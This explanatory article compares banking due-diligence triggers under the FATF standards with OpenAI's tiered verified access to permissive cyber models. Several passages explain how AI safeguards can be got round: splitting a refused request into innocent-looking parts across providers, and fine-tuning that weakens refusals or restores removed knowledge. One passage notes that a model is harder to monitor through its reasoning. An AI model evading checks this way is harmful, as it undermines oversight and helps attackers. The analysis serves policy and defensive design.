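# Customer-based and capability-based triggers for closer checks on AI access

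## What customer-based and capability-based triggers are

Companies that run advanced AI models let most people sign up with an email address and a way to pay. They want to know more before agreeing to some requests for access, so they need a rule for picking those requests out. A *trigger* is the fact about a request that sets off closer checks. A *customer-based trigger* depends on the identity, nationality, ownership or past conduct of the person or firm asking. A *capability-based trigger* depends on what the access would let someone do, regardless of who they are. Governments also choose between these triggers when they write access rules for companies.

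Suppose a user asks for a model that will write working exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system. Security firms write exploits to prove that a flaw is real before they spend money fixing it, and criminals write them to get inside.

A customer-based trigger depends on who the user is. If a security company with known owners and a clean record makes a request, the provider handles it like any other. If the request comes from a firm registered last month whose owners can't be traced, the provider's staff ask for more information, even if the firm only wants to translate restaurant menus. A capability-based trigger depends on what the model can do. If a stranger could use a model to break into systems he couldn't have broken into before, the provider checks everyone who asks for that model, including the well-known security company. Customers who only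 want to translate menus don't need that model, so they aren't checked.

In a *combined design*, the provider bases the depth of its checks on both who the customer is and what they request, so the untraceable firm that wants exploits faces more questions than it would for either fact alone. Banks have long done something similar, applying deeper checks, called enhanced due diligence, to higher-risk cases. According to OpenAI, quoted by the technology news site TechRound, AI "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the signals that the user can be trusted, and the level of access.

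The underlying difficulty is that many skills are *dual-use*, meaning they are useful for both legitimate work and harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could come from someone who intends to patch the code or someone who intends to attack a system that runs it. In biology, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know that, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it.

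A provider that knows nothing about its users has to treat them all alike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore gives its generally available models cautious *safeguards* that block most cyber work, including defenders' work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Closer checks can let a provider lift some of these safeguards for some users.

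### The four grants

A *grant* is the specific thing a provider hands over. Anthropic uses the word on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, where it reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a grant. The word is useful because "access to AI" covers very different things. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. One model with one set of capabilities can reach customers through several grants. Four of them matter here, and they differ in what the holder gains and in how much the provider can still see and undo afterwards.

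The simplest kind is access to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI developers, counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. The customer normally gets such a model as a hosted service, sending requests to and reading answers from a model that runs on computers the provider or a cloud company controls. This gives the customer the model's general abilities, except those the safeguards block. The provider can log the traffic, unless it has agreed to keep no data, as Anthropic has with some customers. It can also close the account, though it cannot take back answers already given. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that closed models also let the provider fix a weakness for every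 user at once.

A model stops being a "frontier" model once its rivals are more than a year ahead, even though a stranger could still do the same things with it. A rule that requires checks only for frontier models therefore stops covering models as they age. Tying the checks to a stated ability, such as writing working exploits, avoids this problem.

Reduced safeguards are a separate grant, even where the model is the same. The model answers some requests from approved users that it would refuse, or that a filter would block, for everyone else. Roland and colleagues explain that refusal training, output filters and similar measures restrict what a model produces but leave its underlying capability intact. The provider therefore does not have to teach the model anything new. Because the provider still hosts the model, it can monitor use and withdraw access. Anthropic, for example, requires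 members of its cyber program to let it retain data by default so that it can look for misuse. Monitoring is harder, though, because a request for an exploit, which would be a warning sign from an ordinary user, is routine for an approved tester, so the provider has to look for subtler signs.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a customer's own data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it writes new drafts in the house style. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' safety policies, quotes one developer that plans to restrict "at-will fine tuning" of frontier models because a customer could train the model on data about dangerous tasks or make it refuse dangerous requests less often. Fine-tuning is therefore another way to get reduced safeguards, and a provider that checks only the customers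 who apply for them can miss those who fine-tune. Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove from a finished model; Roland and colleagues cite work in which a few examples were enough.

The provider's control over a fine-tuned model depends on where the training happens. If the provider runs the training and hosts the result, it can inspect the customer's data beforehand, filter the new model's answers and delete the model if it has to. If the customer does the training on its own machines, it must already have the weights, and the provider can do none of these things.

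*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model without the developer, so the holder gains everything the other grants provide, plus independence from the developer. The developer sees no requests and has no account to close. A contract may require a customer to delete its copy, but the developer cannot enforce this technically, and once the weights are public there may be no contract. Bengio and colleagues note that people can still obtain copies of a published model if someone has rehosted it or stored it locally, and that its developer cannot guarantee that anyone will install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders and that the safeguards in such models are relatively easy to remove.

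A provider that hosts the model can review an applicant's traffic after granting access and reverse a mistaken decision. If it hands over the weights instead, only a check beforehand can prevent misuse. Neither kind of trigger can stop theft, because a thief makes no request, so preventing it depends on the security of the provider's own computers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

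### Trigger, check and prohibition

Discussions of AI access often fail to distinguish between what triggers a check, what the check involves, and what is forbidden to every customer.

A scheme that asks for a passport is not necessarily customer-based, though assuming that it is may be the most common mix-up. If everyone who wants a certain grant has to show a passport, the grant is the trigger and identity is what the provider looks at next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that lists know-your-customer screening (a banking term for establishing who a client is) for "users with high output needs". This screening applies to anybody who wants to draw that much from the model, so its trigger has more in common with a capability-based one than the name of the check suggests.

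Wybitul explicitly separates the trigger, which is the content of the model's answer, from the check, which concerns the user. In his proposal, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and each category has its own form of verification. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user has the required credential. The question about viral surface proteins falls into a high-risk category, for which the user needs a biosafety certificate, while a question about basic biology needs no verification. A customer-based trigger can prompt the same check. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to get AI to cyber defenders first, allows for both kinds of trigger when it calls for know-your-customer criteria specific to "user groups or capability levels".

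A provider's check can also cover matters other than identity, such as what the work is, who will receive the results, or how well the applicant protects its own accounts. If the provider asks a firm about these matters because the firm's ownership looked odd, a customer-based trigger has led to questions about use. A description of any scheme therefore needs to state both what triggers the check and what the check examines.

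Unlike both kinds of trigger, a prohibition still applies after a user passes a check. OpenAI tells its trusted users that they must still follow its usage policies, and lists stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing among the things it aims to prevent. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also blocks prohibited uses for every participant in its program. Our exploit-writing user could therefore pass every check and receive reduced safeguards, but still not be allowed to try the exploit on a stranger's server.

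Prohibitions can apply to customers or to capabilities. Refusing to serve a named person or the residents of a certain country is a prohibition on customers, whereas a customer-based trigger leads to questions that the applicant can still answer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a prohibition based on capability. Its top tier gives users with a legitimate need access to the most capable models, under identity checks and logging, and the provider can revoke that access. Above that tier it sets a ceiling, past which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access regime, whatever credentials a customer has.

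### What classifiers and identity checks can establish

A provider can apply a capability-based trigger when someone applies for a grant, or later, in the middle of a conversation. Checks during a conversation usually require a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) labels each request safe or unsafe and returns the main policy category the request seems to break, a confidence score for that category, and any other categories that apply. The operator decides what to do with the result. It might automatically block a high-confidence case of cyber abuse and pass a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. An operator can also send requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety* describes doing this by routing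 high-risk traffic to a model with weaker cyber skills.

The text a classifier checks may not contain the fact that matters. For example, whether a server test counts as "unauthorised testing" depends on whether the server's owner agreed to it, and a user can easily claim permission falsely. Wybitul describes two kinds of error that result. Over-refusals turn away legitimate users, and under-refusals let harmful requests through. Attackers can deliberately cause under-refusals by splitting a question that any system would refuse, such as how to modify a virus to escape immune detection, into a series of ordinary questions that each look like coursework. A better classifier would misjudge the text less often, but it still would not identify the user.

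Identity verification provides a different and fairly narrow kind of information, namely who the applicant is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the process for online services. The service first collects enough information to single out one real person among its users. It then confirms that the documents provided are genuine and accurate, and finally that they belong to the applicant. The guideline has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the whole process can run remotely with no staff present. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter checking. At the highest, a trained agent deals with the applicant in person and collects at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint.

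Even the highest level establishes only that the applicant is who he claims to be. Temoshok and colleagues state that the guideline does not cover whether he is suitable for a service or entitled to it, and they confine it to natural persons. A company that applies for a grant needs a separate inquiry into what it is and who controls it, because neither can be established from the passport of the employee who filled in the form.

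A real name on an account also does not reveal what its owner intends to do. According to Wybitul, it gives investigators a trail to follow after an incident and provides some deterrence beforehand, since people behave more carefully when they can be found. In *Request Daybreak Access*, an application page for businesses, OpenAI says it does not expect identification and questions about professional use to prevent all misuse, and that it relies on them in combination with its other safeguards.

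Verification ties a person to an account at one moment, but somebody else may log in the next day. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* treats the identity check at enrolment and the physical security key at each later login as separate controls. The key makes it much harder for an outsider to phish or copy the credential, but it does little to stop an owner from lending the key to a colleague or selling the use of the account. By February 2026 OpenAI was also describing models that can work on their own for hours or even days, so the verified person may have done no more than start the job.

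## Banking rules: what triggers enhanced due diligence under the FATF standards

Proposals for checks on AI users, and on buyers of computing power, often borrow from banking, where "know your customer" is an old legal duty. The international standards for when banks must look more closely rely heavily on facts about the customer. They also rely on facts about the product, and a few of their triggers apply regardless of who the customer is. Banking is therefore a precedent for more than customer-based triggers.

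The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, writes these standards, and countries implement them through their own laws. The standards consist of 40 Recommendations and Interpretive Notes that give the details. According to FATF (2025), more than 180 countries have endorsed the Recommendations. FATF issued the current version in 2012 (FATF, 2012) and last amended it in June 2026.

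Recommendation 10 covers the ordinary checks, called customer due diligence. The bank identifies the customer, finds out who ultimately owns or controls it, learns what the account is for, and then monitors whether later transactions fit that picture. It must do this whenever someone opens an account, and also when an occasional customer makes a transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, counting smaller transactions together if they appear linked. The amount of money can therefore trigger even these basic checks, before the bank has considered whether the customer is risky.

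### What raises and lowers the risk

Banks must apply enhanced due diligence where the risk is higher. The Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 gives examples of higher risk in paragraph 15 and of lower risk, where a bank may be able to do less, in paragraph 17. The table condenses both lists from the copy of *Recommendation 10* on the website of the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), a regional partner of FATF. That copy predates February 2025, when FATF changed the item on non-face-to-face business.

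| | Higher risk (paragraph 15) | Lower risk (paragraph 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Unusual circumstances, such as an unexplained distance between bank and customer; non-residents; vehicles for holding personal assets; companies with nominee shareholders or bearer shares; cash-intensive businesses; oddly complex ownership | Financial firms under effective anti-money-laundering supervision; listed companies with disclosure duties; public bodies |
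| Country | Inadequate anti-money-laundering systems; sanctions or embargoes; significant corruption or other crime; support for terrorism, or terrorist organisations at work there | Effective anti-money-laundering systems; little corruption or other crime |
| Product, service, transaction or channel | Private banking; anonymous transactions, which may include cash; non-face-to-face business; payments from unknown or unconnected third parties | Life insurance with a premium below about 1,000 dollars or euros a year, or 2,500 in one payment; pension insurance with no early surrender and no use as collateral; pension schemes that take contributions from wages and don't let members sign over their share; limited services for certain types of customers, meant to widen access |

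The examples are guidance rather than mandatory rules, and they may not fit every case. Of the fourteen higher-risk examples, six concern the customer, four the country, and four the product or the way the money moves. A customer's country of residence is a fact about the customer, so ten of the fourteen are arguably customer-based.

Three of the remaining four also come close to it, since anonymous transactions, remote business and payments from strangers all make it harder for the bank to tell whose money it is handling. The exception is private banking, a personal service for wealthy clients. A private banker usually knows the client very well, so the service is presumably on the list because it handles large sums and offers discretion.

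Among the lower-risk examples, by contrast, products are the largest group, with four of the nine, and most of these are low-risk because of a limit built into the product. A launderer needs to put dirty money in and take clean money out. A life-insurance policy that accepts less than $1,000 a year takes in too little to be useful for this, and a pension policy that nobody can cash in early or borrow against ties the money up for years. This reasoning is capability-based, because the limits restrict criminals as much as anyone else and the bank therefore needs to know less about the holder. The example of limited services for certain types of customers is a combined design, since both the service and the customer have to qualify.

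### The Recommendations with triggers of their own

Paragraph 15 adds its examples to the situations that Recommendations 12 to 16 already cover. FATF groups those five under the heading "Additional measures for specific customers and activities", which is hard to square with the idea that only the customer counts. Four of them are worth sorting by what sets them off, together with Recommendation 19 on higher-risk countries. (Recommendation 14 mostly concerns the licensing of money-transfer businesses.)

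Recommendation 12 has the clearest customer-based trigger. It covers politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold or have held prominent public positions. If a minister from another country applies for an account, the bank must get approval from senior management, ask where his wealth came from and monitor the account more closely, whatever product he wants. For office-holders in the bank's own country, these steps are compulsory only when the relationship is higher-risk for another reason. The rule also covers family members and close associates, so a minister's daughter can trigger the checks even if she has never held office.

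Recommendation 13 covers correspondent banking, in which one bank provides accounts or payments to a bank in another country. The customer is always a foreign financial institution, but the trigger is the service it buys, which lets its own customers move money through a bank that has never met them. If those customers can use the account directly, the first bank must satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked them. An AI developer whose model runs inside another company's app has a similar problem, since the people typing the requests are that company's customers.

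The same Recommendation bars banks from dealing with shell banks, which exist on paper without a real presence or proper supervision. This rule prohibits a type of customer rather than triggering enhanced due diligence.

Recommendation 15, on new technologies, requires a bank to assess the laundering risk of a new product before launch and then manage that risk. The product itself triggers the assessment, even if there are no customers yet. This is the closest the standards come to a purely capability-based trigger, but the assessment covers the bank's own plans, and nobody faces enhanced due diligence as a direct result.

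Recommendation 16 depends on the type of transaction, so it applies equally to well-known customers and strangers. In the February 2025 edition, it is titled "Wire transfers" and requires information about the sender and the recipient to stay with a transfer through the whole chain of banks. The title has since changed to payment transparency, after a revision that Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes 2024-2025 Annual Report* (2026) dates to June 2025.

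Recommendation 19 requires enhanced due diligence on business with people and firms from countries for which FATF has called for it. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that, as of FATF's October 2026 meeting, Myanmar is subject to enhanced due diligence, while Iran and North Korea also face countermeasures. A separate "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses. Being listed there does not by itself require banks to apply enhanced checks to every customer linked to the country.

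HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that, under the British rule, people count as being from a listed country if they live there, but not merely because they were born there. The rule also covers certain transactions in which only one party is established in a listed country. A Londoner with a clean record can therefore trigger the check by paying someone in Myanmar, so a country trigger doesn't always depend on the customer's own country.

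### Why it still looks like a judgement on the customer

Many of the triggers concern products and transactions, yet people describe the system as customer-based, partly because banks assess a business relationship as a whole. Paragraph 19 of the Interpretive Note lists variables such as the purpose of the account, the size of the deposits or transactions, and how regular or long-standing the relationship is. These can raise or lower the risk "either singly or in combination", and the result affects how deep the checks go. The product's risk is therefore one factor in the customer's overall rating.

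The added checks are mostly about the customer. The examples in the Interpretive Note include questions about the customer's occupation, the volume of his assets and where his money came from. A bank may ask these questions only because he wants a private-banking account, but to him they feel like suspicion.

A dentist, for example, buys a life-insurance policy through her bank for $900 a year. She lives in the country, holds no public office and earns an ordinary salary. The policy falls under the low-premium example in paragraph 17, so the bank may be able to use simplified checks, such as inferring the policy's purpose from the type of product instead of asking her.

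Ten years later she sells her practice for $4 million, and the same bank offers her a private-banking account. Private banking is on the higher-risk list, and the level of assets is one of the variables in paragraph 19, so the bank will probably treat the relationship as higher-risk and ask where the money came from. She can show this with the contract of sale. If the bank keeps a single rating for her, its system now lists her as high-risk, even though her passport, address and record haven't changed.

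Meanwhile, her insurance policy still takes in $900 a year and is no more useful to a launderer than before. A bank that applies a single rating to everything she holds will waste effort watching the policy more closely. The bank also can't watch the new account lightly just because it once made only light checks for the policy. Under paragraph 18, a customer who is low-risk for identification is not automatically low-risk for other checks, particularly transaction monitoring.

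If a foreign minister buys the $900 policy, Recommendation 12 still calls for senior approval and questions about his wealth, even though the product is no more dangerous. A fact about either the customer or the product can therefore be enough to trigger closer checks. An AI provider that copied this arrangement would check both a stranger who asks for exploit-writing and a worrying customer who asks for nothing special. That would catch more than a rule requiring both facts, but it would also put more people through checks.

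Banks can also offset a customer's risk by offering a limited product. The News Today's *FATF Updates Guidance to Boost Financial Inclusion While Combating Money Laundering* describes how, in Singapore, the monetary authority and local banks introduced limited-purpose accounts for high-risk people, including ex-offenders. Because of the customer's record, the bank provides only basic services and monitors the account more closely than usual.

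CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for the poor, warns in *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* that restrictive tiers can widen access to banking while limiting the quality of the services people get. An AI provider that offered a weaker model to applicants it had doubts about would face the same complaint, though for many of them a weaker model may be better than a refusal.

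### The February 2025 amendment

FATF's older text listed non-face-to-face business as an example of higher risk without qualification. On 25 February 2025, FATF announced that such business would count as an example only where appropriate measures to reduce the risk are missing. It explained that dealing with customers remotely has become standard practice in many countries and that digital identity systems may have made it safer.

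The old position was already a little awkward. The Interpretive Note treated non-face-to-face business as a warning sign, but another paragraph listed it among the cases where a bank could finish verifying a customer's identity after the relationship had begun, so as not to interrupt normal business.

The change matters for AI because nearly everyone who signs up for a model does so remotely. A rule for AI companies that copied the old wording would flag almost every applicant, so it wouldn't help them choose whom to check. Under the new wording, the trigger depends partly on the bank's own precautions, which are not a feature of the customer or the product. A similar rule for AI would treat a provider that accepts any working email address differently from one that verifies identity remotely to a high standard. It would also give the first provider a reason to improve its precautions, since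 it could then skip some of the deeper checks.

The other changes made that day have a similar effect. Under the older text, which CFATF reproduces, it "could be reasonable" for a country to allow simplified checks where risk was lower. Countries must now allow and encourage them. Supervisors must also take a bank's precautions into account, so that banks don't check harder than the risk warrants. FATF was thinking of the roughly 1.4 billion people without a bank account, many of whom would presumably want only a small and simple one. The reform therefore makes the lower-risk examples, which include the products with built-in limits, matter more in practice.

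### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Banking is a useful model for choosing triggers, but a poor guide to what happens after a check has let the wrong person through. A bank that opens an account for a launderer has further chances to catch him. FATF's Recommendation 11 requires the bank to keep transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct individual payments. The sender's details travel with a transfer, so the next bank sees them too. If either bank suspects that the money comes from crime, it must report this to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that receives such reports. The authorities should then have the power to trace, freeze and confiscate the money.

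This works less well in practice than it sounds. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries rated as low in effectiveness. At a press conference in October 2026, he also cited Thailand, where stolen money can get from a victim's account to an exit from the financial system in three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened. By then the money may well be gone for good, but where the banks have kept their records, investigators can at least see which accounts it passed through.

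Exploit code leaves much less of a trail than a bank transfer. No rule requires it to carry the name of the account that requested it, and a user who has copied it can run it from another computer without involving a second AI company. The provider may have a log of the conversation, but investigators of a break-in have to work out which provider to ask, and may not know that an AI model was involved at all. A user can simply remember advice on altering a virus, so it is even harder to trace, and a court cannot freeze it as it could freeze a bank account.

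Splitting a task also works better against AI providers than against banks. A user can take half of a problem to one company and half to another, and each will see only an innocent-looking part. Launderers split sums too, but they generally want the money back together, and a bank has to add up transactions that appear to be linked. A common reporting system could make splitting tasks less effective by letting AI providers compare suspicious users, but it couldn't track answers once they left a provider's computers.

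The size of a payment, such as a $15,000 transaction or a $900 premium, helps indicate how much harm it could do. The volume of AI usage is a poor measure of potential harm, because one answer that contains a working exploit may do more damage than a million pages of translated menus. The AI equivalent of a capped savings product is therefore a model that can't or won't do the dangerous task, rather than a dangerous model with a small monthly allowance.

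Banks looking for launderers also have an advantage over AI providers, because laundering follows a crime that has already happened. A bank can ask where the money came from and demand papers such as the dentist's contract of sale. An AI provider mostly needs to know what an applicant will do next, which no document can show. Terrorist financing is the closer parallel, because the money may be legal until someone spends it on an attack. Even then, the bank handles a payment that names a recipient, whereas an AI provider may see only a request for code and a claim about whose server the code is for.

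## OpenAI: from one identity check to graded cyber access

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Organization Verification, its first identity check for developers, for its API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Any customer who wanted certain models or features first had to show a government ID. The check worked much like a bank's threshold for large one-off transactions. It was the same for everyone, and its trigger was closer to capability-based than customer-based because it depended on what the customer asked to use.

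The process has since grown. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* stated in October 2026 that a product, feature or model may require identity verification, business verification or both. For identity verification, a person photographs an original, unexpired ID from a supported country and sometimes takes a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans or digital ID cards, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. For business verification, a company gives its legal name, address and activities, along with a tax or registration number if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI may check the answers against official records and screen the company for compliance and other risks. It also requires business verification for advertising, so danger isn't the only reason for these checks.

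Customers who pass can use the model or feature, unless it also needs a separate approval. Those who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI says it cannot manually override results, and it gives no further details about individual decisions.

Some refused users have complained publicly. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike described himself as a long-standing customer in the highest usage tier. He wrote that Persona, the company that checks documents for OpenAI, had accepted his ID in August 2025, but that OpenAI still denied him access. In *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026), another customer blamed a language mismatch in the software that reads IDs, and a cap on retries left no way to correct the mistake. The customer could still use older models but had wanted verification to use specific advanced ones.

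Customers who pass at the first attempt rarely write about it, so these posts don't show how often the check goes wrong. But Mike's account is consistent with OpenAI's list of reasons for refusal, which includes not meeting "current eligibility requirements" as well as blurry or expired documents. An applicant can therefore prove his identity and still be refused without learning why.

### From one refusal boundary to verified users

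Organization Verification determines whether a customer may use a model, but not which requests the model will answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing login details, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these measures could affect people doing ordinary security work, so in February 2026 it started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who passed an automated identity check had fewer requests blocked, while teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program.

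Until then, OpenAI had mostly drawn the same line for every user between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. Wherever the company put that line, it either turned away defenders or helped attackers. The pilot let the line depend partly on the user.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The company instead wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, to guide access to advanced capabilities, and it planned to automate these decisions over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos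 Preview model.

The same post introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests and to have new skills, including binary reverse engineering (working out what compiled software does without its source code). OpenAI added tiers to the program and reserved the new model for the highest ones, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Other approved users got the existing models with fewer interruptions. To move up, users had to give OpenAI more evidence that they were genuine defenders. The company aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

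OpenAI also warned that it might limit access to its permissive models when it can't see how customers use them, such as when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't keep its data or reaches the model through another company's platform. A customer with a perfect record might then get less access than a similar customer whose traffic OpenAI can review.

### One request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates the differences between access levels by testing the same prompt at more than one of them. The lowest level was GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards, the next was GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and the highest was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure.

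In the first prompt, the user asks for a working exploit, with written instructions, for a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. At the default access level, the system may flag the chat and point the user to the trusted-access program. If it doesn't, the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, the instructions and a vulnerable practice server to test it on.

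In the second prompt, the user asks the model to run that exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses and offers to help the user check their own systems without exploiting anything. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for attacking a live target and tests it on a local practice server.

The second prompt, as OpenAI printed it, contains the server's address but no evidence that the owner agreed to the test. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the request because OpenAI has already checked the user and allows only authorised work. A vetted tester who types the wrong address might well get the same help, unless OpenAI's monitoring catches the mistake.

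At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was also hardly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, and didn't expect it to do better on every test. Users who passed the stricter check therefore got reduced safeguards but little extra capability. In June OpenAI released a fuller version, which scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. From then on, users at the top level got somewhat more capability as well as fewer refusals.

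### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two tiers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gave approved users the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, added the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber.

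System-level safeguards run outside the model and screen requests, so OpenAI can switch them off for one account and leave them on for another. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse some requests, and those refusals remain when the safeguards are off. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for approved users that refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests at different levels of access in an internal test. The requests included chaining several exploits together and bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

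Blue makes almost no difference on this test, but OpenAI designed the test to measure what GPT-5.6-Cyber adds for Red customers. The test includes none of the more routine work Blue is for, such as code review or malware analysis, so a security team that mostly patches its own software could still benefit a good deal from Blue.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts a browser's cookies. Cookies are small files that can keep someone logged in to a website, so a thief who has them may not need the password. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, but GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would still block for trusted users, so it presumably treats this request as authorised testing.

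### Which tier opens which model

The table summarizes the rules on OpenAI's Daybreak help page as of November 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer cyber requests, provided the user has turned Daybreak on.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
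| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval for this model |

GPT-5.5-Cyber remains open only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API in February 2027.

Suppose a freelance penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, passes the checks for Blue. GPT-6 Sol then helps her analyse malware that a client has found. If she switches to GPT-6 Astra, the standard safeguards return, even though the client and the malware are the same. She would need Red to reduce them, but OpenAI takes applications for Red only from organisations. It says some individuals may have Red as an exception.

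She then takes a job at a security firm that has Red, and the firm enables it for her. She can now use GPT-5.6 Cyber, as well as Astra with reduced safeguards. The firm needs a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. If a customer's API requests to this model fail, OpenAI tells the customer to check that they come from an approved network address. A request she sends from a hotel room will probably fail unless she connects through the firm's network.

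OpenAI therefore asks more of the same verified person as the model gets stronger. Daybreak combines customer-based and capability-based triggers, because the safeguards depend on both the user's identity and the model she chooses.

The tiers seem to roughly follow capability. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it placed both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber at "High" for cybersecurity. Astra reached the next level, "Critical", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The same article notes that Astra is better behaved overall than its predecessor but harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. That difficulty may be another reason to check users more carefully before giving them access.

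An outside test suggests the same. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. The institute tested the models without the safeguards in their public versions, so the results indicate what Red users might be able to do with Astra that Blue users can't do with GPT-5.6 Sol.

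Capability doesn't explain every row of the table, though. GPT-5.6 Cyber has the same "High" rating as GPT-5.6 Sol but requires Red, presumably because it refuses so little. The treatment of GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to explain. Blue users get reduced safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol, so they lose some help when they move to the newer version. The newer model may have passed some capability threshold, or OpenAI may be cautious with recent releases. The company is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, so the access level required for a particular model may drop over time.

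### GPT-6 Cyber and the complaints about Blue

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the model of the same name on 5 November 2026. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical and gave it first to selected Red customers, and planned to include all approved Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used it to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

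Test scores for such a model can reflect either its skill or how often it refuses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks on one benchmark, while Astra under Blue refused all of them. Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so its score of zero doesn't show that it lacks the skill. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Cyber is a better guide to skill, since both models refuse little. On a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1 per cent. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders have done little to verify them so far.

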